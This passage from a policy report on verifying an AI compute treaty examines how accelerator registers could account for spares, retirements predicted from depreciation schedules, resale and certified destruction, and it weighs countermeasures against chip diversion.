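| Arfeen and colleagues, simulation | about 2,500 GPUs for 32,000 | 7.6% | about 7,600 |
| Cui and colleagues, simulation | 40–160 GPUs for 800 | 5–20% | 5,000–20,000 |

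The count also depends on what "spare" means. Nvidia recommends that large jobs use 16 of the 18 servers in each GB200 rack, which leaves two (11%) for small jobs. It doesn't call those two spares, but an operator could stop the small jobs and use the servers to replace failed ones.

All of these figures concern spares inside a cluster. Operators don't appear to publish how many accelerators they keep on shelves, but repair times allow a rough estimate. If the example site has 500 modules away for repair on average and failures are independent, about 550 replacements would be enough 99% of the time.

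### Why totals, power readings and attestation miss them

An operator at the example site could truthfully declare 100,000 "operating" accelerators and leave out 7,000. Declaring "installed" accelerators would raise the figure to 105,500 but still leave out the 1,500 on shelves. By the draft treaty's estimate, 1,500 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about eight days. A spare stock of 5,000 would need a little over two days, and 20,000 about 14 hours. Some other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, and 5,000 would need more than six years to reach it.

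A powered-down accelerator draws no power and can't attest, whether it is in the storeroom or has left the country. So neither attestation nor the power sensors that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests would reveal that one was missing.

Both methods are better at revealing accelerators that the operator switches on at a declared site, though power readings could still fail to reveal small additions. An H100 module draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them would add up to 0.7 megawatts to the 70 megawatts that the site's other modules can draw. Ordinary changes in workload could hide that 1% increase.

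The draft treaty could make powered-down hardware much more common. If the technical body decides it can't adequately check what the chips are doing, Scher and colleagues would have the operator switch them off, with inspectors or other approved methods continually confirming that they stay off. An empty rack also draws no power, so the verifier would need to check separately that the accelerators are still there.

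### List every working accelerator

The most important remedy is to require an entry for every working accelerator, whatever its state, with a status such as "in use", "hot spare", "cold standby", "vendor stock" or "awaiting diagnosis". The operator already has the serial numbers from delivery records, so this adds little work. AWS's own software does something similar, recording how many spare servers are configured and how many are available in each rack.

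The custody rule for repairs would also work for vendor stock. The site would list the accelerator and name the vendor as owner. Scher and Thiergart propose that companies document each transfer and period of storage along the chip supply chain. The verifier could compare these records with the site's list.

An accelerator that supports attestation should attest when it goes into storage and again when it comes out. This would catch an operator who shelved a dead module under a working module's serial number. It would not show where the accelerator was between the two attestations, so the verifier also needs some control over the storeroom.

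### Seal or film the storeroom

In Baker's scheme, storage facilities are declared locations that inspectors can visit, just as they can visit data centers. Cameras would watch for chips leaving, and inspectors would compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. They would also check that nobody was using the storage site as a data center. During a visit, they would watch the exits so that staff could not move chips out of a room before it was inspected.

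Power readings are more useful for a storeroom than for the whole site. If someone ran 1,000 H100s in the storeroom, the extra 0.7 megawatts would stand out on a meter that served only that room.

Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, and Scher and colleagues cite more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities. But a seal on the storeroom door would be impractical at a site that replaces 11 modules a day. The operator could instead keep 100 accelerators unsealed, enough for about nine days, and store the other 900 in sealed crates of 100. The verifier would need to watch a crate being opened about 40 times a year, in person or by camera, and seal new crates as repaired modules came back. Only the 100 unsealed accelerators could then be removed unnoticed, though that is still six times the draft treaty's threshold.

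Cameras are less disruptive than seals, but they show boxes rather than serial numbers. An operator could remove a working module and leave a dead one in its packaging. Seals are therefore better for accelerators that will stay in storage for months, and cameras are better for those that technicians use every day.

### Cap the powered-down stock

A cap would limit how many accelerators an operator could divert or activate at once. If it covered hot spares, it would seriously reduce the reliability of training, because hot spares save the most time after a failure. The verifier has less reason to limit hot spares, since they are switched on and can attest regularly. The cap could therefore apply only to powered-down accelerators, which would not slow fast recovery.

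For the example site, a cap of 2% would allow 2,000 powered-down accelerators, well above the 550 needed to cover repairs at a 4% failure rate and more than the roughly 1,200 needed at 9%. But it might not be enough during a bad period. Arfeen and colleagues cite a study in which failure rates in a cluster of 16,000 A100s varied sevenfold. A sustained sevenfold rise at the example site would put 3,500 modules in repair at once, so the verifier should be able to raise the cap temporarily after confirming the increase from repairers' records.

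Small sites need proportionally more spares than large ones. ByteDance's method sets aside enough machines to cover the number of failures in 99% of cases, which means two for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. A 2% cap would let a site with 63 eight-GPU servers keep only 10 spare accelerators, barely more than one server's worth. A fixed minimum allowance would avoid this.

Better software can also replace some hot spares. Arfeen and colleagues describe a way for a group of GPUs to keep training when some of them fail. In their simulations, throughput fell by about 3% even at very high failure levels, or by under 1% in racks that could give the remaining GPUs extra power. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) covers a kind of training in which some machines generate answers and others update the model. When an updating machine fails, a generating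 machine takes its place, so the replacement does useful work until it is needed. Both machines must have identical hardware and be in the same data center, and the method doesn't work if generation and updating strictly alternate.

These methods weaken the 5–20% projections as a case for large reserves. Operators still need cold standby, because a technician eventually has to replace a dead module.

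An operator could try to get around the cap by relabelling shelf stock as "awaiting diagnosis". A time limit on that status would make this harder. According to *SIGMA*, automation cut the average time to detect a fault and validate a node from about 56 hours to five between March and July 2025, assuming replacement hardware was available immediately. A 14-day limit would leave plenty of time for most tests. After 14 days, the accelerator would have to return to use, go for repair or count toward the cap.

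### Require notice only when capacity grows

Requiring notice before every activation would defeat the purpose of having spares. AWS software automatically replaces a faulty server with a spare in the same rack, and waiting for a person to file a notice first would delay the job. For one-for-one replacements, the operator could instead include the activation in the weekly batch report on swaps.

Advance notice makes more sense when an operator wants to run more accelerators than it has declared as in use. Adding 1,000 accelerators requires free slots, power and cooling, so the operator would normally know well over 14 days ahead. The verifier could use the notice period to arrange for someone to watch the crates being opened and for each accelerator to attest when it starts. If the operator gave no notice, unexpected attestations or higher power use might reveal the extra accelerators at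 the declared site. To detect accelerators being taken elsewhere, the verifier would have to rely on seals, cameras and storeroom inspections.

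## Predicting retirements from depreciation schedules

Planned replacement removes about 5,000 accelerators a quarter from the example site, five times as many as failures do, and most of them still work. A verifier would therefore like an independent estimate of how many should be leaving. Company accounts state how many years a company expects its servers to last, but accelerators often run for years longer and some leave much sooner, so the accounts can't show how many retirements an honest operator should declare. They can still help a verifier decide which entries to ask about.

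### How companies spread the cost of a server

When a company buys a server, its accounts spread the price over several years instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. This period is called the useful life, and it should match how long the company expects to use the server. Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, the charge is the same every year. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The annual charge is $10,000 with a four-year life and $5,000 with an eight-year life, so the longer life raises reported profit although the chip is the same. Once a four-year life ends, the chip's value in the accounts is zero and the charges stop, but the company can keep running the chip for as long as it likes.

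US-listed companies disclose useful lives in the notes to their annual financial statements. Amazon's table, which edgar.tools reproduces, lists five to six years for "servers and networking equipment" at the end of 2025 and has no separate line for AI accelerators. When a company changes a useful life, the notes also give the date and the effect on profit. Government laboratories and most private companies publish nothing comparable.

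Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment a year later. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, or 10 cents a share.

Meta made the opposite change on the same date, raising the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years. It expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the change added $2.59 billion to that year's net income, or $1.00 a share.

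Alphabet and Microsoft both lengthened their depreciation schedules from four years to six in their 2023 financial years, and Oracle went from five to six in its 2025 financial year. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, adopted a six-year schedule in 2023. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that six years was still the usual figure in September 2026.

### From purchases to expected retirements

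The simplest estimate moves each year's purchases forward by the useful life. If L is the life in years:

expected retirements in year t + L = accelerators bought in year t

For a site that buys the same number of accelerators every year, this means dividing the stock by L. The example site has 100,000 accelerators, and about 1,000 fail each quarter.

| Useful life | Retirements per year | Retirements per quarter | Compared with failures |
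|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 25,000 | 6,250 | 6.3 times |
| Five years | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| Six years | about 16,700 | about 4,170 | 4.2 times |

All three useful lives are within the range large companies have used in recent years. Choosing four years instead of six changes the estimate by about 2,080 accelerators a quarter, twice the number of failures.

The error is larger for a growing fleet. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed GPUs grows by 50% a year, 61% are two years old or younger, compared with 33% in a fleet that isn't growing. If the example site had grown at that rate and its accelerators lasted five years, only about 7,600 would be due to retire in the next year, instead of 20,000.

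Suppose instead that the site bought 10,000 accelerators in 2023, 30,000 in 2024 and 60,000 in 2025:

| Useful life | Due in 2027 | Due in 2028 | Due in 2029 | Due in 2030 | Due in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Five years | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Six years | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The prediction for 2029 could be 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000. A verifier could soften these jumps by assuming that each batch leaves over several years. If a quarter of each batch left after four years, half after five and the rest after six, the estimate for 2029 would be:

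0.25 × 60,000 + 0.5 × 30,000 + 0.25 × 10,000 = 32,500

The shares in this calculation are invented. A verifier could replace them with real ones after observing a few batches of chips leave service, which would take years.

Repairs also put newer modules into older batches. If 4% of modules go back to the vendor each year and are replaced with different ones, about 18% of the original modules will be gone after five years, or nearly 3,700 in a batch of 20,000 accelerators. The replacements will probably be retired with the rest of the server, so the register should give each one the purchase date of the module it replaced.

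The accounts supply only L, because they record purchases in dollars and for broad classes of equipment. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* shows that Meta's servers and network assets had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier, but the total includes ordinary servers and network switches. Alphabet's main figure, for "technical infrastructure", is even broader: servers and network equipment make up only about 60% of it, and the rest is mostly land and buildings (edgar.tools, 2026). The number of accelerators bought each year would have to come from the register or from vendors' sales records.

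### Why the dates are often wrong

A company can change the useful life it assigns to its hardware without touching the hardware itself. If an operator that buys 20,000 accelerators a year shortens their assigned life from six years to five, two years' purchases become fully depreciated in the same year. The verifier's estimate of retirements doubles to 40,000 for that year, then returns to 20,000.

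Amazon's A100s are a test of the method. AWS began renting them out in 2020, so if they had a five-year life, AWS would have retired the first ones in 2025. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke is somewhat cautious about the remark, since AWS might have had unused A100s to swap in. If the remark is accurate, the method would have predicted a wave of retirements that didn't happen.

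Older accelerators can move from training models to running finished ones, which is often less demanding. CoreWeave's executives described this work as a way to get the most value from their chips (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). An accelerator that makes this move hasn't retired, so its register entry should stay open.

If the example site kept its accelerators for eight years, it would retire about 3,125 each quarter. A verifier who expected 5,000 would find 1,875 fewer retirements than predicted, even though nothing was wrong.

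An operator may also replace hardware early. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A site already using all its available power could therefore do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s, even if the A100s all still work and would make money elsewhere.

### The dispute over how long AI chips last

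Since late 2025, investors have argued about whether useful lives of five or six years are too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Critics like him argue that new chips come out so quickly that older ones lose their value well before the accounts show it. According to Zeoli, these critics assume a useful life of three years.

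Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed in November 2026, saying that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. Rental prices partly support his view. CoreWeave said in August 2026 that its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, though Gerut notes that some investors still worry about how long those chips will last. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, also concludes that rents for older chips weaken Burry's argument.

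Zeoli's figures show how both sides can be partly right. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. An H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years. Its earning power falls quickly, as Burry's side expects, but it would still bring in about $12,000 in the sixth year, so the owner has little reason to switch it off.

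The A100 has a longer record. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about 40 cents an hour. If rents kept falling by 18% a year, as they have on average since 2020, even the cheapest A100s would cover their running costs until about 2031. An owner could still remove them sooner to free space and power for something more profitable.

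The claim that chips physically wear out within three years has weaker support. Goedecke traces it to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview with an investment research service. Google has since said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a verifier, because it is about when a chip's cost should count against profit, and the register records when the chip leaves. Burry could be right about profits even if every A100 stayed in its rack until 2030. Rajgopal likewise argues that old chips that still work don't prove the accounts right, and that replacing chips quickly doesn't prove the old ones have lost their value.

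A verifier should also be careful about treating other published lifespans as separate evidence. The lifespans in Epoch AI's model of data center costs, for example, come partly from the same depreciation disclosures. The model estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven, which gives operators a reason to keep old hardware running.

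### Evidence from Titan and Summit

Titan, a retired supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Its life of nearly seven years is weak evidence that GPUs have long useful lives, because many of its GPUs didn't last that long. According to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on titan* (2018), GPU-related job failures rose sharply in 2015, and the laboratory decided to replace about half of the GPUs.

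A forecast based on the Titan supercomputer's lifespan would have missed roughly 9,300 GPUs that left the machine midway through its life because of an unexpected defect. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the failures to corrosion of a resistor on the GPU boards and finds that they were closely linked to how well the cooling air carried heat away.

Researchers have interpreted the Titan data very differently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, concludes from it that GPUs lasted about 2.8 years before failing, and assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. At that rate, only about 34% of GPUs would survive three years. Goedecke uses the survival curves for the best-cooled third of Titan's GPUs, more than 95% of which were still working after three years. After six years, survival in that group ranged from over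 60% to over 90%, depending on the GPU's position.

Goedecke's reading is the better guide to a well-cooled site without a defect, and *GATE*'s figure is too pessimistic for general use. But Titan as a whole had both poorly cooled positions and a defect, and a verifier couldn't rule out either at a new site. Both readings rely on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), which counts three rounds of repairs to the GPUs, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

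Summit, Titan's successor, had about 27,700 Nvidia V100s. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 112 of them, or 0.4%, had uncorrectable double-bit memory errors between January 2020 and May 2022. The monthly number of these errors stayed fairly steady, with no sign that the memory was wearing out. Zeoli applies the 0.4% to five and a half years of use, but the logs cover less than two and a half years. The figure also leaves out GPUs that failed in other ways.

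Summit also shows that an announced retirement date can slip. The laboratory had planned to shut it down at the start of 2024 but kept it running until November because staff thought it could still benefit researchers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. For most of that year, a forecast based on the original plan would have counted more than 27,000 working GPUs as retired.

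Staff sometimes moved Summit's GPUs between servers, but Oles and colleagues could still follow each one because the servers logged every GPU's serial number and position whenever they restarted. A register could use the same kind of log to confirm that an old accelerator had moved within a site instead of leaving it.

### Better signals in the same accounts

Accelerated depreciation is more informative than the useful life because it follows a decision to retire particular equipment. Suppose a $40,000 accelerator has a six-year useful life. After three years, $20,000 of its cost has not yet been depreciated. If the company then decides to retire it within six months, it has to charge the full $20,000 over those months instead of the usual $3,300 or so.

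Amazon reported such a charge in its 2024 annual report. According to an excerpt on CapEdge, the company decided, mainly in the last quarter, to retire some servers and networking equipment early, and recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges. Deep Quarry, a newsletter on company filings, reports that Amazon expected these retirements to reduce its 2025 operating income by a further $0.6 billion. A verifier who saw the $920 million charge could therefore have asked about the equipment while it was probably still on site.

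The number of accelerators involved can't be worked out from the charge alone. At $20,000 each, $920 million would correspond to 46,000 accelerators. But if AWS has never retired an A100 server, the equipment must have been something else, perhaps servers with no accelerators.

Write-downs are a weaker signal. A company writes down equipment when it no longer expects to recover the value in its accounts. Under US rules, it usually tests a whole group of assets at once, so worthless chips in a profitable group may not trigger a write-down. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* records no material write-downs from 2023 to 2025, but some accelerators may still have left its fleet. Write-down totals can also include unrelated property, such as the physical stores that accounted for most of Amazon's write-downs in the last quarter of 2025.

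Fully depreciated accelerators can leave without any charge to profit, but their removal still changes the balance sheet. Accumulated depreciation is the total that a company has charged so far on the property and equipment it still holds. When it disposes of something, it takes that item's share out of the total. A verifier can therefore estimate disposals:

depreciation on removed assets = opening total + charge for the year − closing total

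Meta's accumulated depreciation rose by $14 billion in 2025, from $43.3 billion to $57.3 billion. If it had charged, say, $18 billion in depreciation that year, the assets it removed from its books would have had about $4 billion in accumulated depreciation. For fully depreciated equipment, that amount would equal the original cost. The estimate also covers buildings and other property, so it is useful mainly as a warning. If a company declared tens of thousands of retired accelerators but its accounts showed almost no disposals, the verifier should ask why.

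Of these signals, only cloud companies' withdrawal notices specify a particular chip model. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 machines in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure had retired its V100s a year earlier, after eight years. Both clouds retired Nvidia's older K80 after about seven years, and chip failure was not the reason for any of these withdrawals.

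These ages start at the model's launch, so they overstate how long individual chips were in use. A V100 that Azure bought two years after launch would have been six years old at retirement, in line with the accounts. The notices also don't give quantities, and a cloud company could move withdrawn chips to its own internal work. Still, a verifier would know which entries should change status around the announced date, and could ask about any that didn't.

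### What a gap would justify asking

For the example site, useful lives of four to eight years give 3,125 to 6,250 retirements a quarter. A declaration outside that range is worth asking about, but there are so many honest explanations that the gap alone isn't evidence of diversion. An operator could also overstate retirements and stay within the range, for example by declaring 5,500 when the true figure was 4,500. Comparing purchases and retirements batch by batch is more useful.

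If fewer accelerators have retired than expected, the operator will probably say that the old ones still work. In that case they should still be on site, and the verifier can ask to see some of them. The accelerators reaching the end of a five- or six-year life in 2026 are mostly A100s and older models, which can't attest as H100s and later models can. Inspectors would have to check the older ones in person, or the operator could provide restart logs like Summit's as weaker evidence.

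If more accelerators have retired than expected, the verifier should ask why the operator replaced them early and where they went. A planned refresh should leave purchase orders for the new hardware and a dated decision to retire the old. The operator's internal asset list, which it needs to calculate depreciation, should show the date it bought each item or batch and the date it removed that entry from the accounts. An operator that had reported working accelerators as retired would have to falsify these records too, or explain to its auditors why equipment it claimed to have retired was still on the books.

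## Recording resale, refurbishment and destruction

Purchase orders and asset lists can show why an accelerator left its rack, but not what happened to it afterwards. Most of the roughly 20,000 accelerators that the example site retires each year still work, so retirement is a poor reason to delete an entry. As with repairs, the entry should stay open until another registered holder confirms receipt or a destruction certificate, made under oversight, shows that the accelerator is permanently unusable.

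### Where retired accelerators go

| What the owner does | What changes | Who lists the accelerator next |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses it elsewhere | Location, perhaps status | The same owner |
| Sells it through a broker | Owner, holder and location | The broker, then the final buyer |
| Returns it to the vendor | Owner and holder | The vendor |
| Sends it for refurbishment | Holder, perhaps the module's serial number | The refurbisher |
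| Sells it for parts | Package and board may separate | The salvager, until every package has a new holder or a certificate |
| Scraps it | Holder | The recycler, until there is a certificate |

Modules from the same server can end up in different ways. A broker might buy a machine with eight modules, resell six, strip one for parts and scrap the last. If the first owner reported only "server sold", the register would not show what happened to any of the eight.

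Some chip models should rarely reach a broker. In a study from before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis noted that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD sold cloud access to their in-house chips rather than the chips themselves. If such a chip turned up in a dealer's stock, the verifier would have good reason to ask how it got there.

### What used accelerators are worth

A used accelerator's value depends on what it can still earn. At the September 2026 rents that Zeoli reports, an A100 rented out all year without idle time would earn about $5,400 to $10,300 after running costs. Rents are likely to fall and every cloud has idle hours, so a buyer would pay much less than several years of those earnings, but still far more than the chip's value as scrap metal.

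The calculations below assume an illustrative sale price of $5,000 per accelerator. At that price, the example site could sell the accelerators it retires in a year for $100 million.

Large owners can sell no more chips than they retire. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips. If owners replaced these every five years, they would retire about 4 million a year. The current number is probably much lower because so much of the world's stock is new. Owners also reuse some of the chips they retire, which leaves fewer to sell.

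Some buyers use old hardware in large quantities. Cao and colleagues' cluster had 128 second-hand V100s with at least 16 gigabytes of memory each. Its total of at least 2,048 gigabytes was well above the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes for an unmonitored cluster.

Owners often hand retired servers to asset-disposal firms, which wipe or shred the storage drives, resell what they can and send the rest for recycling. The firms issue certificates mainly to reassure customers that no data will leak, so the certificates tend to identify drives. To support a register of accelerators, the firms would also have to record the serial number of every package and module, and who received each one.

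### Two reports for every sale

The seller should file a notice before shipment, and the buyer should file a confirmation on arrival. The notice would give the package and module numbers, the condition of each unit, the buyer, the destination and the carrier. The buyer would read the numbers from the hardware instead of copying them from the invoice, and add the date and exact location. Until the two reports match, the units would stay listed under the seller with the status "sold, awaiting confirmation".

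Suppose the example site sells 400 H100s:

| Day | Event | Entries with the seller | Entries with the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seller files its notice | 400 | 0 |
| 14 | Carrier collects the shipment | 400 | 0 |
| 20 | Buyer confirms 397 serial numbers | 3 | 397 |
| 30 | Deadline for explaining the difference | 3, marked "missing" | 397 |

The seller now has to find out whether the three were never packed or were lost on the way, or whether the buyer misread their numbers. If 1% of the site's retirements ended this way, 200 accelerators a year would need an explanation.

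This two-sided report is a proposal, but it would fit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty's technical body would track every sale of AI chips, with a presumption of approval for sales within and between member states. It could also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the hardware at each stage.

The rule gives the seller a strong reason to press the buyer for confirmation, because the seller remains accountable for hardware it no longer has. It could hold back part of a discount until the buyer confirms delivery. The rule is much weaker if the two sides collude, or if the buyer is a shell company that confirms delivery and then disappears. To guard against diversion during shipment, Baker suggests filming the whole journey and checking serial numbers at declared sites soon afterwards. The buyer would also need a declared address that inspectors could visit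 before the seller's entry closed.

Brokers would have to accept much more oversight than they are used to. Like a busy repair depot, a warehouse with 400 boxed H100s would exceed the draft's limit even if the chips were unconnected, so it would have to be declared and monitored.

### US proposals for recording transfers

Convergence Analysis proposed that BIS register high-end chips and require a report whenever one changed hands. Foreign companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers. The group expected such a policy to rely on paperwork because it thought security features on the chips would be hard to build and easy to bypass. It also considered an executive order more likely than a law.

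Congress has since moved toward almost the opposite combination. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make security checks on exported AI chips mandatory and leave a central record optional. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act offered in June, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The department could require sellers, distributors and others to supply the information.

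That record could include second-hand sales abroad, because the text covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. But it does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Sales between American companies and the destruction of their chips at home could therefore go unrecorded.

The text is also vague about what the record would contain. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an earlier discussion draft, included the drafters' bracketed question, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The 2026 version drops the question but specifies only a chip's location and user, not its condition or whether it has been destroyed. Disposal appears in one of the optional security checks, under which a US-based company could periodically attest that all its chips abroad were accounted for, provided it kept secure control of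 their operation, repair and disposal.

Another option is a signal that confirms a chip's location, but a chip stops responding when its owner unplugs it for sale. Commerce could require a report whenever a security check fails to rule out illegal diversion. Without a linked record of sales and disposals, ordinary retirements could produce many of these reports. On-site inventories would help with unplugged hardware, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that they are only one of about four options Commerce would choose from.

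The expected cost to the government is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees and $12 million through 2031. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license would have to answer requests for information, and the office expects them to have that information readily available. But the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of two-sided reporting, because answering an occasional request is much less work than reporting every sale.

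Industry opposition has focused on tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. This dispute is largely irrelevant to transfer reports, which need no new technology.

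The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that it was one of three chip bills headed for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says the defense package could come out within days. Even if the Act passes, US law would still impose no general duty to report transfers unless the final text goes further than the June version.

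### Selling in lots too small to count

Under the draft treaty's exemption for small groups of chips, an owner could sell 400 H100s as 25 lots of 16, and none of the buyers would have to register them. If all 25 buyers were fronts for one organization, it could combine the lots and reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

Even a single lot could be enough to break another of the draft's rules. Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. They estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so a buyer with one lot could start with a powerful model that anyone can download and reach the stricter limit in 73 days.

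The draft forbids owners to combine or network small groups of chips into a larger cluster, or to rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Under the draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers to report hidden clusters. These rules would be hard to enforce against a buyer who used 25 company names, because nobody would have a complete list of who bought what.

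The threshold also weakens as hardware ages. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit allows 16 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost only $80,000 at the assumed resale price.

A better rule would apply the threshold only when hardware first enters the register. Once listed, an accelerator would stay listed until someone certified its destruction, however small the next buyer was. If the example site sold all its retired accelerators in lots of 16, it would make 1,250 sales a year, or about 24 a week. The verifier could add up each buyer's purchases over several years and look for buyers that share owners, addresses or bank accounts.

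Small buyers would lose some privacy and have to do some paperwork. A university laboratory that bought four old accelerators could file one confirmation at purchase and then report only if it moved, sold or disposed of them. Buyers could easily ignore this lighter duty, but an inspector could at least start from the original seller's notice.

### Counting broken chips as functional

Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as functional until their destruction is certified. The treaty also prohibits destroying chips without oversight, and salvaging or reselling components from broken or surplus hardware without express permission.

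Counting dead chips as functional removes much of the benefit of a false failure report. An operator that reported 40 working accelerators as dead would still have 40 entries on its register and would eventually have to hand over 40 accelerators for destruction. To keep the working ones, it would have to obtain 40 dead accelerators and label them falsely.

The drawback is that dead hardware accumulates. Suppose one in ten of the example site's 4,000 repairs a year ends with a module that nobody can fix. If the technical body visited once a year, there could be up to 400 dead modules at the site or with its repairers by the time it arrived, and they would count toward the permitted capacity of whoever held them. Retired accelerators are a larger problem because 20,000 leave the racks every year. A site at its limit would have to sell or destroy the working ones before it could switch on their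 replacements, although the draft doesn't require owners to destroy them.

It is unclear how the salvage rule would apply to working modules. If "hardware" means the whole server, a broker who removes eight good modules from a retired machine is reselling components and needs express permission. If it means the chip, the modules are ordinary chips, and their sale has a presumption of approval. The second reading is more practical, since under the first, brokers could sell used accelerators only inside complete servers.

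Refurbishers would struggle under either reading. A repairer who takes a voltage regulator from a dead board to fix another is salvaging a component, even though the part does no computing. The technical body could solve this by giving standing permission to salvage heat sinks, connectors and power parts, while still requiring a separate report for each package or piece of memory.

### Elimination sites compared with storage

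Baker describes dedicated elimination facilities, where a recycler might, for example, recover the metals. To prevent false reports of destruction, inspectors would watch a specified procedure, and surveillance equipment would run when they were away. His alternative is to require a period of storage before elimination, so that the chips are unusable or obsolete by the time anyone could divert them.

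Arms control offers precedents for destroying equipment and for monitoring it in storage. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors were to monitor the areas where Iran stored its surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Inspectors could check and destroy accelerators fairly quickly. If reading a module's serial numbers and feeding it into a shredder took one minute, the example site's 20,000 yearly retirements would take 333 hours. At that pace, 4 million retirements a year worldwide would need only about 34 full-time inspectors. Travel, transport and disputed serial numbers would probably take more time than the shredding.

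Storage is less attractive because accelerators stay useful for a long time. By Zeoli's figures, even the cheapest A100s could cover their running costs until about 2031. Ten years of storage would leave the example site with 200,000 old accelerators, twice as many as it had in use. Someone would have to guard them throughout, and a government that left the agreement would have a large reserve ready to install.

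The draft treaty's limits also reduce the benefit of waiting. They are fixed numbers of operations, so 1,000 A100s that could reach the training limit in 74 days today could do it just as fast in 2036. Chips become obsolete when competitors have much better ones, so an agreement that restricts new production would slow this.

| Policy | Resale value kept, at $5,000 each | Hardware waiting at the example site | Main weakness |
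|---|---|---|---|
| Resale with two-sided reports | Up to $100 million a year | Only unsold units | Buyers may divert the hardware later |
| Prompt destruction of everything retired | None | Up to 5,000 with quarterly visits | Wastes working accelerators |
| Ten years of storage, then destruction | None | 200,000 | Creates a large reserve |

Destroying every retired accelerator would therefore cost the example site up to $100 million a year in lost sales. It would also waste energy and materials, because buyers who would have used old hardware would have to buy new chips or go without. Metal recycling recovers only a small part of the resale value. For an agreement that tolerates some unmonitored computing, resale with reports from both seller and buyer is the better default, with destruction for units that nobody can repair. Under a treaty as strict as Scher and colleagues', the loss would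 be easier to justify.

Confidentiality is less of a concern for standard Nvidia hardware, because the models and serial numbers inspectors would see are already on the register. Using a shared elimination site could still reveal when each company replaces its hardware. Companies that design their own chips would risk revealing more if outsiders handled the chips. They could shred them on their own premises with an inspector present, which would also avoid the risk of losing chips in transit.

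### What counts as destroyed

Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods of destruction to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. The details are worth settling early, because even a treaty with extensive inspections can leave room for argument about partial destruction. Baker recounts that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile.

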